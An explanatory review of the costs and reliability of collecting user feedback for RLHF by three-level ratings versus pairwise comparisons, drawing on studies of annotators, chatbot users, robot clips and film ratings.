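# Three-level user ratings and pairwise comparisons as training feedback from real users

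## Two ways to ask a user about an answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers turned to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can recognise one. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is "far easier" to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Developers have mostly paid people for these judgements, but the users of a deployed system already read its answers and know what they wanted from them. A developer who wants to learn from those users can either show them one answer and ask for a grade (correct, partially correct or wrong) or show them two answers and ask which is better.

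### From a judgement to a changed model

Training on feedback starts from a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The model receives a prompt, which is the user's request and the conversation before it, and writes an answer. Somebody judges the answer, and the developer converts the judgement into a reward, a number that training tries to increase. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with a high reward more probable and answers with a low reward less so. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's training in much the same way. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

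Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training changes those probabilities rather than storing a verdict on one answer, so a judgement about one question can change the answers to many others.

People can judge only a small share of the answers that training needs, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on the human judgements to predict the reward of a new answer. They then train the policy on the predicted rewards. A developer can also skip the reward model and give each reply a number based directly on its label, such as 1 for "correct" and something less for "partially correct". Pairwise comparisons have mostly been used to train reward models, whereas the best-known work with three-level labels turned them directly into rewards, which makes the two kinds of feedback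 harder to compare.

### A half-right answer

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, built a question-answering system that copies its answers from Wikipedia paragraphs. One person asked it where the name St Albans comes from. The paragraph opens with "St Albans takes its name from the first British saint, Alban", and the system answered "Alban". That is true, but it explains little to a reader who has never heard of Alban. The person marked the answer "partially correct".

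In three-level feedback, a user gives a single answer one of three ordered labels. Gao and colleagues told people to choose "correct" when the system answered the question, or when it rightly reported that the paragraph didn't contain an answer. "Wrong" was for an answer that missed the question altogether, or for a report of "unanswerable" when the paragraph did contain the answer. "Partially correct" was for an answer that covered only part of the question or included irrelevant material. One person chose "partially correct" after asking who the main suspect in the Jack the Ripper murders was. The system had answered "an educated upper-class man, possibly a doctor", which describes a type of suspect but doesn't name anyone.

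In a pairwise comparison, a user chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system had shown "Alban" beside "the first British saint, Alban". Most users would presumably pick the fuller answer, so "Alban" would lose. It would win against "Bede", the historian whose account of the saint the same paragraph mentions. A user grading "Alban" would have no reason to change the label between these two cases, but the result of a comparison depends on the other answer.

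Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data only has to be better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. In a forum thread titled *Stupid Feature*, one ChatGPT user complained of having to choose between two wrong answers, and on another occasion between two that differed in little more than a capital letter. Some interfaces don't force a choice. Arena, a public site where people compare models, includes a button for a tie.

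On the other hand, users comparing two answers don't have to decide how complete an answer must be to count as correct, as they do when labeling. One person will accept "Alban" and another will want "Saint Alban", so their labels will differ even though they would agree on which answer is better.

The thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under a chatbot's answer are a two-level version of three-level feedback. They have no middle option, so a user who thinks "Alban" is half right has to choose thumbs up, choose thumbs down or give no rating. The term graded feedback covers both kinds and any other ordered set of labels for a single answer.

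Current products use both questions. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer tool AI Studio, covers thumbs ratings of single answers and an occasional side-by-side vote between two. OpenAI used thumbs data as a reward signal in training a 2025 model update, which it withdrew within days. It also looks at side-by-side preferences when it tests a new model on a small group of users. Some products also ask three-level questions, though not always for training. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes asks how a session is going. The possible replies are bad, fine and good, according to Agnost AI, a vendor of analytics for AI products. The question is about the whole session, not one answer, and under its *Data usage* policy Anthropic cannot train its models on the replies.

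Researchers use "ordinal" in two senses. In statistics, labels are ordinal if they have an order but no fixed distances. "Correct" ranks above "partially correct", which ranks above "wrong", but the two steps may not be equally large. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, use "ordinal" for pairwise comparisons and "cardinal" for numeric scores. "Ordinal feedback" can therefore mean either graded labels or pairwise comparisons, but from here on it means only graded labels. A threshold is the point on a person's internal scale of quality where they switch from one label to the next. Ordinal regression is a method that predicts an ordered label without assuming equal distances between the levels.

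### Users and annotators

A user uses the system for their own purposes and may also give feedback, while an annotator is paid to judge model answers. Both may see the same buttons, but they press them in very different circumstances.

The annotators for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained sexual content), and then ranked all the outputs for the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes pictures of their screen. Annotators also work from written guidance. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) tells them to read the prompt and both responses, then mark their preference on a slider from 1 to 8. If the two responses seem equal, they are to choose 4 or 5, depending on which one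 they prefer even slightly.

Employers also select and supervise these people. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes projects that required a university degree, gave annotators a tutorial, kept only those who agreed with experts, or ran a chat channel for difficult cases. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, with the first weeks spent partly on calibration.

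A user gets none of this. The person who asked about St Albans wanted an answer and has little reason to stay once they have it. They may also be unable to judge it well, since people tend to ask about things they do not know. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and similar systems and identified verifiability, the difficulty of checking an answer, as one of four barriers to good feedback. They also cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4 percent of which contained any feedback. That count covers remarks that users typed, not clicks on a button, but it suggests that people seldom volunteer a judgement.

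Giving feedback can also reduce a user's privacy. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or down may make the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. But users have an advantage over annotators because they know what they wanted, while an annotator judging someone else's prompt has to guess.

Research on "users" often blurs this line, as in the St Albans example. Gao and colleagues' participants were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They passed a qualification test and earned 65 cents for each piece of feedback, or roughly $15 an hour. They asked their own questions, on topics they picked from a list, which makes them more like users than most annotators are. But their pay depended on giving feedback, and their instructions told them to read the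 whole paragraph whenever the system reported that it had no answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how often real users would reply or how much effort they would put into checking.

### The dispute

Comparison became the standard way to collect feedback from paid annotators. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) reports that early projects asked for rankings of several answers, scores followed by a ranking, or choices between two answers. Developers then often reduced all of these to pairs, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For ChatGPT, OpenAI sampled several versions of a message and had its trainers rank them. Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data, and reports that common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings, if at all, as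 supplementary information. Even when annotators record how much better one answer is, developers may keep only which answer was preferred. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

Gao and colleagues instead chose three-level ratings. They considered pairwise comparison suitable for paid annotators but "less suitable for soliciting feedback from actual users". They chose three labels because these add little to the user's effort, and gave each label a fixed reward. They treated learning as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees the reward only for the answer it gave. They offered the claim about users as a reason for their design and ran no experiment to support it. They called for later work to compare a learned reward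 model with rewards assigned directly to labels. That test would show which way of processing replies trains a better model, but not which question users are willing to answer.

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues made an earlier version of this argument in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019). They objected that existing methods required numeric rewards or replies in a set format. Paid annotators might accept this, they wrote, but it forced "unnatural workflows" on unpaid people who were having a conversation. Their chatbot instead asked people what it should have said and learned from their free-form replies. *RLHF Deciphered* credits them with the view that preference feedback is plausible for paid labelers but not for real users, but their objection was not aimed at comparisons. If it holds, it counts against a row of three buttons about as much as against a choice between two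 answers.

The more common view is that people compare more reliably than they score. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, such as guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising taglines, and found that comparisons were faster and contained fewer errors than numeric answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues also write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, although each one provides relatively little information. *RLHF Deciphered*, however, cites work by Kreutzer and colleagues in which annotators agreed with one another no more often on preferences than on ratings.

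These two positions could both be right. Gao and colleagues are concerned with what one can reasonably ask of somebody who came for an answer, while Shah and colleagues measured the quality of replies from people already paid to give them. Shah and colleagues also did not test three-level labels. Guessing the distance between two cities as a number is much harder than deciding whether "Alban" is a complete answer, so applying their result to the three buttons would require further evidence.

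Burden, informativeness and suitability for reward learning are separate criteria for judging the two formats. Burden includes the text users have to read, the decision they have to make and the interruption to whatever they were doing. Informativeness is how much a reply reveals about the quality of an answer, after allowing for careless and inconsistent replies. Suitability for reward learning is how well the replies convert into a reward that improves the policy. With labels, somebody has to decide, or a model has to learn, how much "partially correct" is worth. With comparisons, the developer needs a rule that turns wins and losses into rewards, and has to remember that an answer may have won only because the other one was worse.

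## What each question costs the user

Gao and colleagues chose three labels because they expected users to find them less work than comparing answers. Whether they were right depends on what users have to do besides click, which can include reading, judging, waiting and being interrupted. Ratings and comparisons differ most in how much users have to read. Users have usually read the answer they're rating already, because they wanted it, but to make a comparison they have to read a second one.

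### Reading, judging and waiting

The times in the table are invented to illustrate the difference. Suppose a user reads four words a second, so a 20-word answer takes 5 seconds and a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes. The table leaves out the time spent reading the first answer, because the user would have read it anyway.

| | Short answer (20 words) | Long answer (600 words) |
|---|---|---|
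| Rating | 2 s to judge + 1 s to click = 3 s | 4 s to judge + 1 s to click = 5 s |
| Comparison | 5 s to read + 3 s to judge + 1 s to click = 9 s | 150 s to read + 10 s to judge + 1 s to click = 161 s |

On these figures, a comparison takes three times as long as a rating when the answers are short and about thirty times as long when they are long. Few users would read a second long answer word for word. If this user skims it in 40 seconds, the comparison takes 51 seconds, still about ten times as long as the rating.

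The table assumes that the user can judge an answer just by reading it. Someone who asks where St Albans got its name might need a minute with an encyclopedia before pressing "correct", so the rating would take 63 seconds. The same person could see within 9 seconds that "the first British saint, Alban" is a more helpful answer than "Alban", without checking either. Rating is quick when the user can easily tell whether the answer worked, for instance because they ran the code. Otherwise, it may take longer than a comparison.

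Some outputs take much longer to compare than text does. In Code Arena, users ask two hidden models to build a website, then choose the one they prefer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses Code Arena votes, but only from users who spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the sites. This quality filter doesn't measure how long people typically take, but the paper evidently treats votes made in under a minute as unreliable.

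Pairwise comparisons also make users wait for the slower of two answers. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two completions of their code, one above the other. The extension holds back the first completion until the second is ready, so that speed doesn't influence the choice. The longer programmers waited, the less likely they were to accept either completion. Chi and colleagues cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing faster pairs of models more often.

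### Rating and comparing robot clips

White, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured both questions directly in robotics. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposed a way to train simulated robots on ratings and tested it against pairwise comparisons with 20 non-experts. Seven of them trained a robot called Cheetah to run to the right as fast as possible, seven trained one called Swimmer on its standard task, and six taught one called Hopper to do a backflip.

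In a study by White and colleagues, each participant used a rating method and a preference method on the same robot, in random order, for 30 minutes each with a ten-minute break between them. To give a rating, they watched one clip of 1 to 2 seconds and put it in one of two classes, such as good or bad. To give a preference, they watched two such clips and chose the better one. Beforehand, the researchers showed them examples of desired and undesired behaviour and let them practise if they asked to.

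Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute, so a preference took roughly 60 percent longer than a rating (about 6.9 seconds versus 4.3). On the Cheetah task, a preference took more than twice as long, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

These figures count replies, but each comparison covers two clips. People got through about 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating, because the second clip added only 2.6 seconds. That could matter to a developer who pays annotators by the hour and wants them to look at as many clips as possible. For a user, the time per reply matters more, and here the experiment probably understates the advantage of ratings. Some of the 4.3 seconds per rating went on watching the clip, whereas a chatbot user has already read the answer before being asked to rate it.

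Robot clips are also a poor substitute for long texts. A second clip adds a second or two of viewing, but a second long answer can add minutes of reading, so the gap would probably widen. The participants also had no middle label. One might have slowed them down by giving them more to consider, or sped them up by sparing them a forced choice about mediocre clips. In a separate test, one of the paper's authors rated Cheetah clips using two to eight labels, and the robot learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. That test had only three runs per setting and didn't measure the effort of rating.

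After each method, the participants answered questions about how hard they had worked, how successful they had been, and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt. When they evaluated the two methods side by side at the end, they found pairwise comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and thought they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked both methods equally. White and colleagues give this last result less weight because liking is subjective, and mention one participant who preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. But the other questions were subjective too, and an unpaid user's willingness to answer a question again may depend on whether they like it.

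The study is fairly good evidence that rating a short clip takes less time than comparing two, but much weaker evidence about which kind of feedback trains a better robot. Overall, the robots learned about as well from ratings as from preferences, or better. One participant's ratings left Cheetah with a final reward below −10, while every other run ended above zero and usually above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't understand the task, so they also plot only the three best participants, for whom ratings are consistently ahead. But dropping four of seven people after seeing the results removes much more than one bad run, and real users misunderstand things too. For Hopper, White and colleagues compared videos of the best robot from each method and judged that the one trained on ratings did the better backflip.

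### What a third label adds

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, gives a better idea of what extra labels cost. Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, had 348 people rate films and the helpfulness of product reviews on four scales. Their average times per item, in seconds, were:

| | Like button | Thumbs up or down | Five stars | 100-point slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
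| Films | 3.12 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 5.13 |
| Product reviews | 13.59 | 15.47 | 16.39 | 17.06 |

Sparling and Sen did not test three labels, but the time to choose among three would presumably fall between the times for thumbs and stars, which did not differ significantly. Adding "partially correct" to "correct" and "wrong" therefore probably adds less than a second to the average user's rating time. Shah and colleagues' finding that numeric answers took longer than comparisons is thus less of a concern for three buttons.

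The film ratings are the closer parallel to chatbot ratings. People had already seen the films they rated, just as a chatbot user has already read the answer, but they had to read each review before rating it. Rating a review took over 11 seconds longer on average than rating a film, while using stars instead of thumbs added less than a second for either. If that holds for chatbots, a developer who wants to spare users effort should pay more attention to how much they have to read than to the number of buttons.

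The times are approximate. Sparling and Sen divided the time spent on each page by the number of items on it, and people skipped 44 percent of the films, so an actual film rating took longer than the time in the table. They also awarded points for speed and accuracy, which an ordinary website doesn't do.

Users may take longest to choose the middle label. When people rated reviews with stars, they took about 2.5 seconds longer to give three stars than one. Sparling and Sen suggest that this is because people more easily recall things they react to strongly. If the same is true of answers, "partially correct" takes longer to choose than the labels on either side of it, which could be a problem if users in a hurry avoid it.

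However, more labels did not clearly make people think harder. Sparling and Sen measured how quickly people noticed a button slowly turning red while they were rating. People noticed it sooner when they had only a like button, but the differences between thumbs, stars and the slider were not significant. People also preferred some choice of rating to none. They were least satisfied with the like button and the slider, while 83 percent liked the stars and 54 percent liked the thumbs.

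Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) found that coarse scales such as thumbs take less time, but each rating is less useful for predicting what a person will like. They proposed a measure called preference bits per second, the information a system gains about a person's taste for each second of that person's time. The same measure could in principle be used to decide whether a comparison is worth the extra reading, if somebody could estimate the information in each reply. However, it doesn't account for people who don't reply.

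*Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) cites a Variety report that thumbs drew 200 percent more ratings than five stars in a 2016 Netflix test with hundreds of thousands of users. Netflix then dropped the stars and called the thumbs "simpler and more intuitive". Sparling and Sen's participants took about the same time with both scales, so speed is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Perhaps people found it easier to see what a thumb was for. A thumbs down also removed the title from the user's homepage, while a chatbot user who presses thumbs down usually gets no such immediate benefit.

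Netflix has since gone back to a finer scale. Its *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* announced a third button for people who love a title. The three labels are "Not for me", "I like this" and "Love this!", as The Streamable's *Confirmed* reports. The middle label is favourable, so a member who thought a film was half good still has no label for it. Netflix's change is therefore not much of a guide to how users would treat "partially correct".

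### When a comparison is cheap

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site, now called Arena, uses comparisons to make rating easier for users. Its developers saw no way to get so many different visitors to apply the same grading standard, so they asked only which answer was better. Visitors can also choose "tie" or "both are bad", and they can keep chatting until they have a preference. Gao and colleagues take the opposite view, but they had different users in mind. Somebody who visits a site for comparing models wants to see two answers, and also gets to use the models for free, while somebody with a question about St Albans probably wants only one answer.

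Judging a single item can also involve comparing it with others. *Exploring the Design Space of Rating Interfaces*, an anonymous draft for a 2012 conference, describes 16 people who each rated 20 films with several interfaces. One interface had ten stars, another showed the person's earlier ratings beside the stars, and a third used a series of pairwise choices to place each film in a ranked list. With plain stars, one participant had to remember what they had meant by a 7 and an 8. Another liked ranking because "you don't have to quantify anything", while a third participant complained that some films were not comparable, since one might be funny and another have a great story.

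People were faster with the stars and displayed history than with the pairwise choices, but the pairwise interface needed up to four or five choices to place one film, so a single comparison wasn't necessarily slow. Mental demand did not differ significantly between the interfaces. The participants also didn't care much about speed. Nine considered accuracy more important and only one put speed first. One participant said that after a two-hour film another 30 seconds hardly mattered. A user who has just spent an hour on a task with a chatbot might feel the same way, but one who asked for a single fact probably wouldn't.

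A larger experiment found no time advantage for ratings. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, paid 360 people to give repeated feedback to a system that adjusted either news summaries or the colours of photographs. Some people rated one result at a time on a slider, some chose between two, and others rated or ranked longer lists. For summaries, a rating and a comparison took about the same time, and a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by about twelve to one. For photographs, ratings took longer. People using the slider also went through more rounds before they stopped.

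These results fit the arithmetic about long answers better than they seem to. Ou and colleagues' system kept the best option so far in each pair, so people often had only one new summary to read. The rating scale was a slider, the slowest scale in Sparling and Sen's survey. The participants were also more like annotators than users, because they looked at every summary only to judge it and hadn't already read one for their own purposes.

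In 2023, ChatGPT users who regenerated an answer could say whether the new one was better, worse or the same. This pairwise comparison added no reading, since they had asked for the second answer and presumably read both. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 63 percent had answered this question, not far below the 76 percent who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. The drawback is that a developer can ask it only when a user wants another answer, which probably happens more often when the first was bad.

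### Interruption

Users can easily ignore a row of rating buttons under an answer, so ratings take effort mainly from the people who give them. A side-by-side comparison adds work for everyone who sees it, because they have to decide which answer to read even if they don't intend to vote. If one user in a hundred votes, a developer who wants ten votes has to show two answers to a thousand people. Some of them may be glad of a second answer, especially if the first is poor, but the 990 who don't vote have their use disrupted without contributing anything to training.

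Stopping to compare two responses may not hurt the user's later work on the task. In the user study for *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), two thirds of the participants compared two plans and then carried one out to solve a problem. The rest skipped the comparison but could switch plans along the way. Those who compared first were about as accurate, and took about as long to carry out the plan, as those who skipped the comparison and never switched. The comparison itself still took extra time.

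Asking less often also limits interruption. Claude Code does this by asking about whole sessions, and users can turn the survey off or set the probability that it appears. Anthropic's policy mentions only one of the possible replies, "Dismiss", so it doesn't confirm the three labels that Agnost AI reports. The survey stores the rating without any of the conversation. Users may then see a second question asking whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, which the program uploads only if they agree.

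Anthropic calls the survey a "simple product satisfaction metric" and bans training on both the replies and the transcripts that users share. The ratings alone would be hard to train on anyway. A user who presses "fine" after two hours of work hasn't indicated which answers were good, and the stored rating doesn't include the answers. Asking about each answer would solve this, but it would interrupt users more often.

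### How often users reply

Users rarely click even the simplest rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. The study sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in 2025. They could click thumbs up or down on every response. Across about 6,300 conversations, containing around 36,000 turns, they rated about 200 turns, or 0.6 percent, in roughly 2 percent of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. The same developers expressed clear satisfaction or frustration in about 8 percent of turns through the wording of their next message, which took no extra effort.

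The rate was lower still in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, where users can press and hold a message to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1 percent of the model's messages received one. Pressing and holding takes longer than clicking, and the option is easier to overlook than a visible button. A heart also expresses more than mild approval, so some satisfied users would not have given one even if it had been easier.

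By contrast, 53 percent of the respondents in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had used ChatGPT's thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. But Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who had given feedback, partly through enthusiast forums, and relied on their memories. Someone who rated one answer in a long conversation could also count that as a time they gave feedback, despite leaving nearly all the answers unrated. The survey is more useful for understanding why people don't give feedback. About 95 percent of those who had given feedback found it easy, and the most common reason for not giving any was not knowing about the option. So the effort of clicking can't be the main obstacle, and a more visible button might increase feedback more than a simpler scale would.

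Copilot Arena provides the closest thing to a response rate for side-by-side answers. It shows programmers two completions, and they vote by accepting one with a keyboard shortcut, so voting takes no extra click. They can ignore both by continuing to type. Over three months, Chi and colleagues served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, about seven votes each. Users voted on about 0.26 percent of pairs if each suggestion was a pair, or about 0.5 percent if each completion counted as a suggestion. The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that people considered both.

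This is close to the rate for thumbs at Google, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The completions appear while a programmer is typing, and many who ignored them may not have wanted any code at that moment. The developers who didn't click a thumb had asked the assistant for something and had presumably read the response. Finding out which question users answer more often would require randomly assigning users of the same product to one or the other.

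## How reliable the answers are

Ratings and comparisons both include careless replies. A user may press "correct" after missing a mistake, or pick the left-hand answer after barely looking at the right-hand one. Ratings are also unreliable because people use the same labels to mean different things, and comparisons because many pairs of answers are too close for anyone to choose between consistently.

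### Errors in ratings

Suppose two users both think an answer's quality is 7 out of 10. The lenient user calls anything above 6 "correct", while the strict user requires more than 8. The lenient user therefore presses "correct" and the strict user presses "partially correct", even though they agree about the answer's quality.

Even experts use rating scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Individual specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, 10 percent of the time, and another 81 percent. Each specialist judged one of three categories of painting, so differences between the paintings may explain part of the gap. But the specialists had seen reference paintings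 for the score levels and could look at them again at any time. Chatbot users have no such examples, so their thresholds for each score probably differ more.

Differences in how strictly users rate matter more when strict and lenient users ask different questions. For example, if lawyers are strict and mostly ask about law, a model trained on everyone's labels may underrate its legal answers.

A person's own thresholds can also shift. Shah and colleagues mention biases that change over time as a weakness of scores. *DARC* (2026), which evaluated a language model's answers with both 0-to-10 ratings and comparisons, kept a description of the scale on the screen but still allows for "session effects" in the ratings. Drift within a session matters more for an annotator who rates hundreds of answers in a row than for a user who rates one a week. But users may become stricter over months as they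 get used to better models.

Earlier answers can also affect what a user expects. A user might rate a decent answer "partially correct" after three excellent answers, but "correct" after three failures. Comparisons partly avoid this problem because the user judges both answers at the same time, with the same expectations.

Gao and colleagues' definition of the middle label, "partially correct", covers missing or irrelevant material, but not an answer that is part true and part false, such as "Alban, a Roman emperor". Such answers were rare from a system that copied its text from Wikipedia, but chatbots write their own text and often mix truth with error. Two users could agree on what is wrong with such an answer and still choose different labels. A developer who sees "partially correct" also can't tell whether the model should have written more or made less up. Even with written definitions,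 Gao and colleagues estimated the noise in their labels at about 18 percent.

### Errors in comparisons

People often change their minds about close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. This rose to 74 percent for pairs where they had first found one answer much better, and fell to 59 percent where they had found it only slightly better.

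With so few pairs, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some participants may also have switched to the "about the same" option, so reversals were probably rarer than these figures suggest. However, the researchers had selected the 15 pairs out of 100 for each person that differed most in substance. People might choose even less consistently between two ordinary answers from the same model. The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 821 judgments.

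The painting specialists were more consistent. When Zhao and colleagues repeated some pairs, individual specialists gave the same reply 78 to 93 percent of the time. But they could see a pair again after as few as ten others, rather than three days later.

Inattention adds further errors. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its first 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour. A developer can include test questions in an annotator's work, but few users would tolerate them. Attentive people also disagree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed both attention checks agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive in only 56 percent of comparisons, when chance alone would have given 50 percent. They would presumably agree more often on a factual question, such as whether a date was right.

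The order of the answers on the screen can affect a close decision. *DARC* randomised which answer appeared on the left, which stops this bias from systematically favouring one model but doesn't make any single vote more accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each specialist chose painting A between 52.8 and 70.0 percent of the time. They may have favoured one side, or the better painting may have been A more often. The specialists also differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to about a quarter of the time. A tie button therefore brings thresholds back into comparisons, because people disagree about how large a difference has to be to matter.

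People may also choose an answer for a feature that is easy to see, such as its length. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks. They had instructed the model to write at three quality levels, and lawyers comparing two documents chose the one from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. But the higher-level documents tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-level documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length.

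This may not be a mistake, since a thorough legal document may need more words. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no such pattern in a broader set of tasks, where the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Those answers were all fairly short, so length had less chance to matter.

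### Scoring and comparing in seven tasks

Shah and colleagues tested both kinds of judgement on tasks ranging from matters of taste to matters of fact. For each task, they paid 100 Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents each and randomly assigned them to give either numbers or comparisons, with roughly 50 people in each group. They accepted only workers with at least 100 approved jobs and an approval rate of 95 percent.

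| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Time, comparisons | Time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 10 advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes in 8 paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing 10 people's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating 16 distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
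| Estimating the frequencies of 10 piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of 20 image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

To compare the two versions, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into pairwise choices. If someone guessed an age of 40 for one photograph and 35 for the next, that counted as choosing the first person as the older. In the five tasks with known answers, the error is the share of choices that were wrong, with equal scores counting as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so their error is how often people disagreed with one another.

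Direct comparisons had fewer errors than scores in all seven tasks, so people evidently don't compare two items by privately scoring both and checking which score is higher. If they did, a developer would lose nothing by asking for the scores instead. This follows from the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory under which no transformation of data can add information to it.

A person can tell which of the two circles is larger without working out how much of its box each one fills. If they estimate the two areas separately, each estimate has its own error, and the difference between the estimates contains both errors. Suppose the circles fill 30 and 35 percent of their boxes and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the person will put the circles in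 the wrong order 36 percent of the time.

Shah and colleagues compared scores from the same person, so differences in how leniently people score can't explain these results. Somebody who overestimated every circle by ten points would still have ordered them correctly. A developer who pools ratings from many users has to deal with users' different thresholds for each rating as well as the errors in the table.

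The speed advantage is less certain because the times are medians for a whole task, and Shah and colleagues don't report how many pairs they showed. If each photograph appeared in one pair, people estimated ten ages in one version and made five comparisons in the other. Each comparison would then have taken 6.2 seconds, not much less than the 7.0 seconds for each age estimate. The age comparisons did not link all ten photographs, which is consistent with this. If the other tasks also used each item once, comparisons were much faster per reply only for spelling mistakes and city distances, and slower for taglines, at about 50 seconds against 34.

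Individual errors matter less when several people judge the same thing. Shah and colleagues repeatedly sampled five people from each version of three tasks and estimated the true values from their answers. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the estimated order matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Comparisons did better on all three tasks: 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling, 0.55 against 0.09 for distances and 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes. They also rescaled both sets of estimates to the same range and checked the values themselves. Comparisons did better for distances and notes but very slightly worse for spelling.

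This evidence doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable than three-level ratings, because choosing one of three labels takes much less precision than estimating a distance in miles or rating relevance out of 100. The method of counting errors would also overstate the errors in three-level ratings. If two answers both deserved "correct" and the user labelled them that way, the tie would still count as half an error.

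### When the two kinds of reply disagree

Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing a scale with few levels, because their specialists rated paintings on a five-point scale and later compared the same paintings in pairs. When the researchers converted the scores into comparisons, all five specialists in a panel agreed on 28.7 percent of pairs. When the specialists compared the paintings directly, all five agreed on 42.4 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.306 to 0.373.

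That is a real but modest gain, and it took much more work. The specialists spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating, mainly because they made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores. They also rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, when they knew them better.

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study were also better at comparing than scoring. Their scores ranked the document of higher intended quality first 54.2 percent of the time, while their comparisons did so 66.9 percent of the time. Scoring a document with a detailed checklist took a median of 4.7 minutes, and a comparison took 1.9. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, two documents of different quality received the same number of points. A single overall label is much quicker to give than a checklist score, so we can infer little about three-level ratings from the difference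 in time. The ties are more relevant, because coarse labels will also fail to separate many answers that differ in quality.

Bansal and colleagues found greater disagreement. Mechanical Turk workers judged 500 pairs of answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, either by rating each answer from 1 to 7 or by choosing between them, with "equal" as an option. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, which matched the direct comparisons for only 40.6 percent of pairs.

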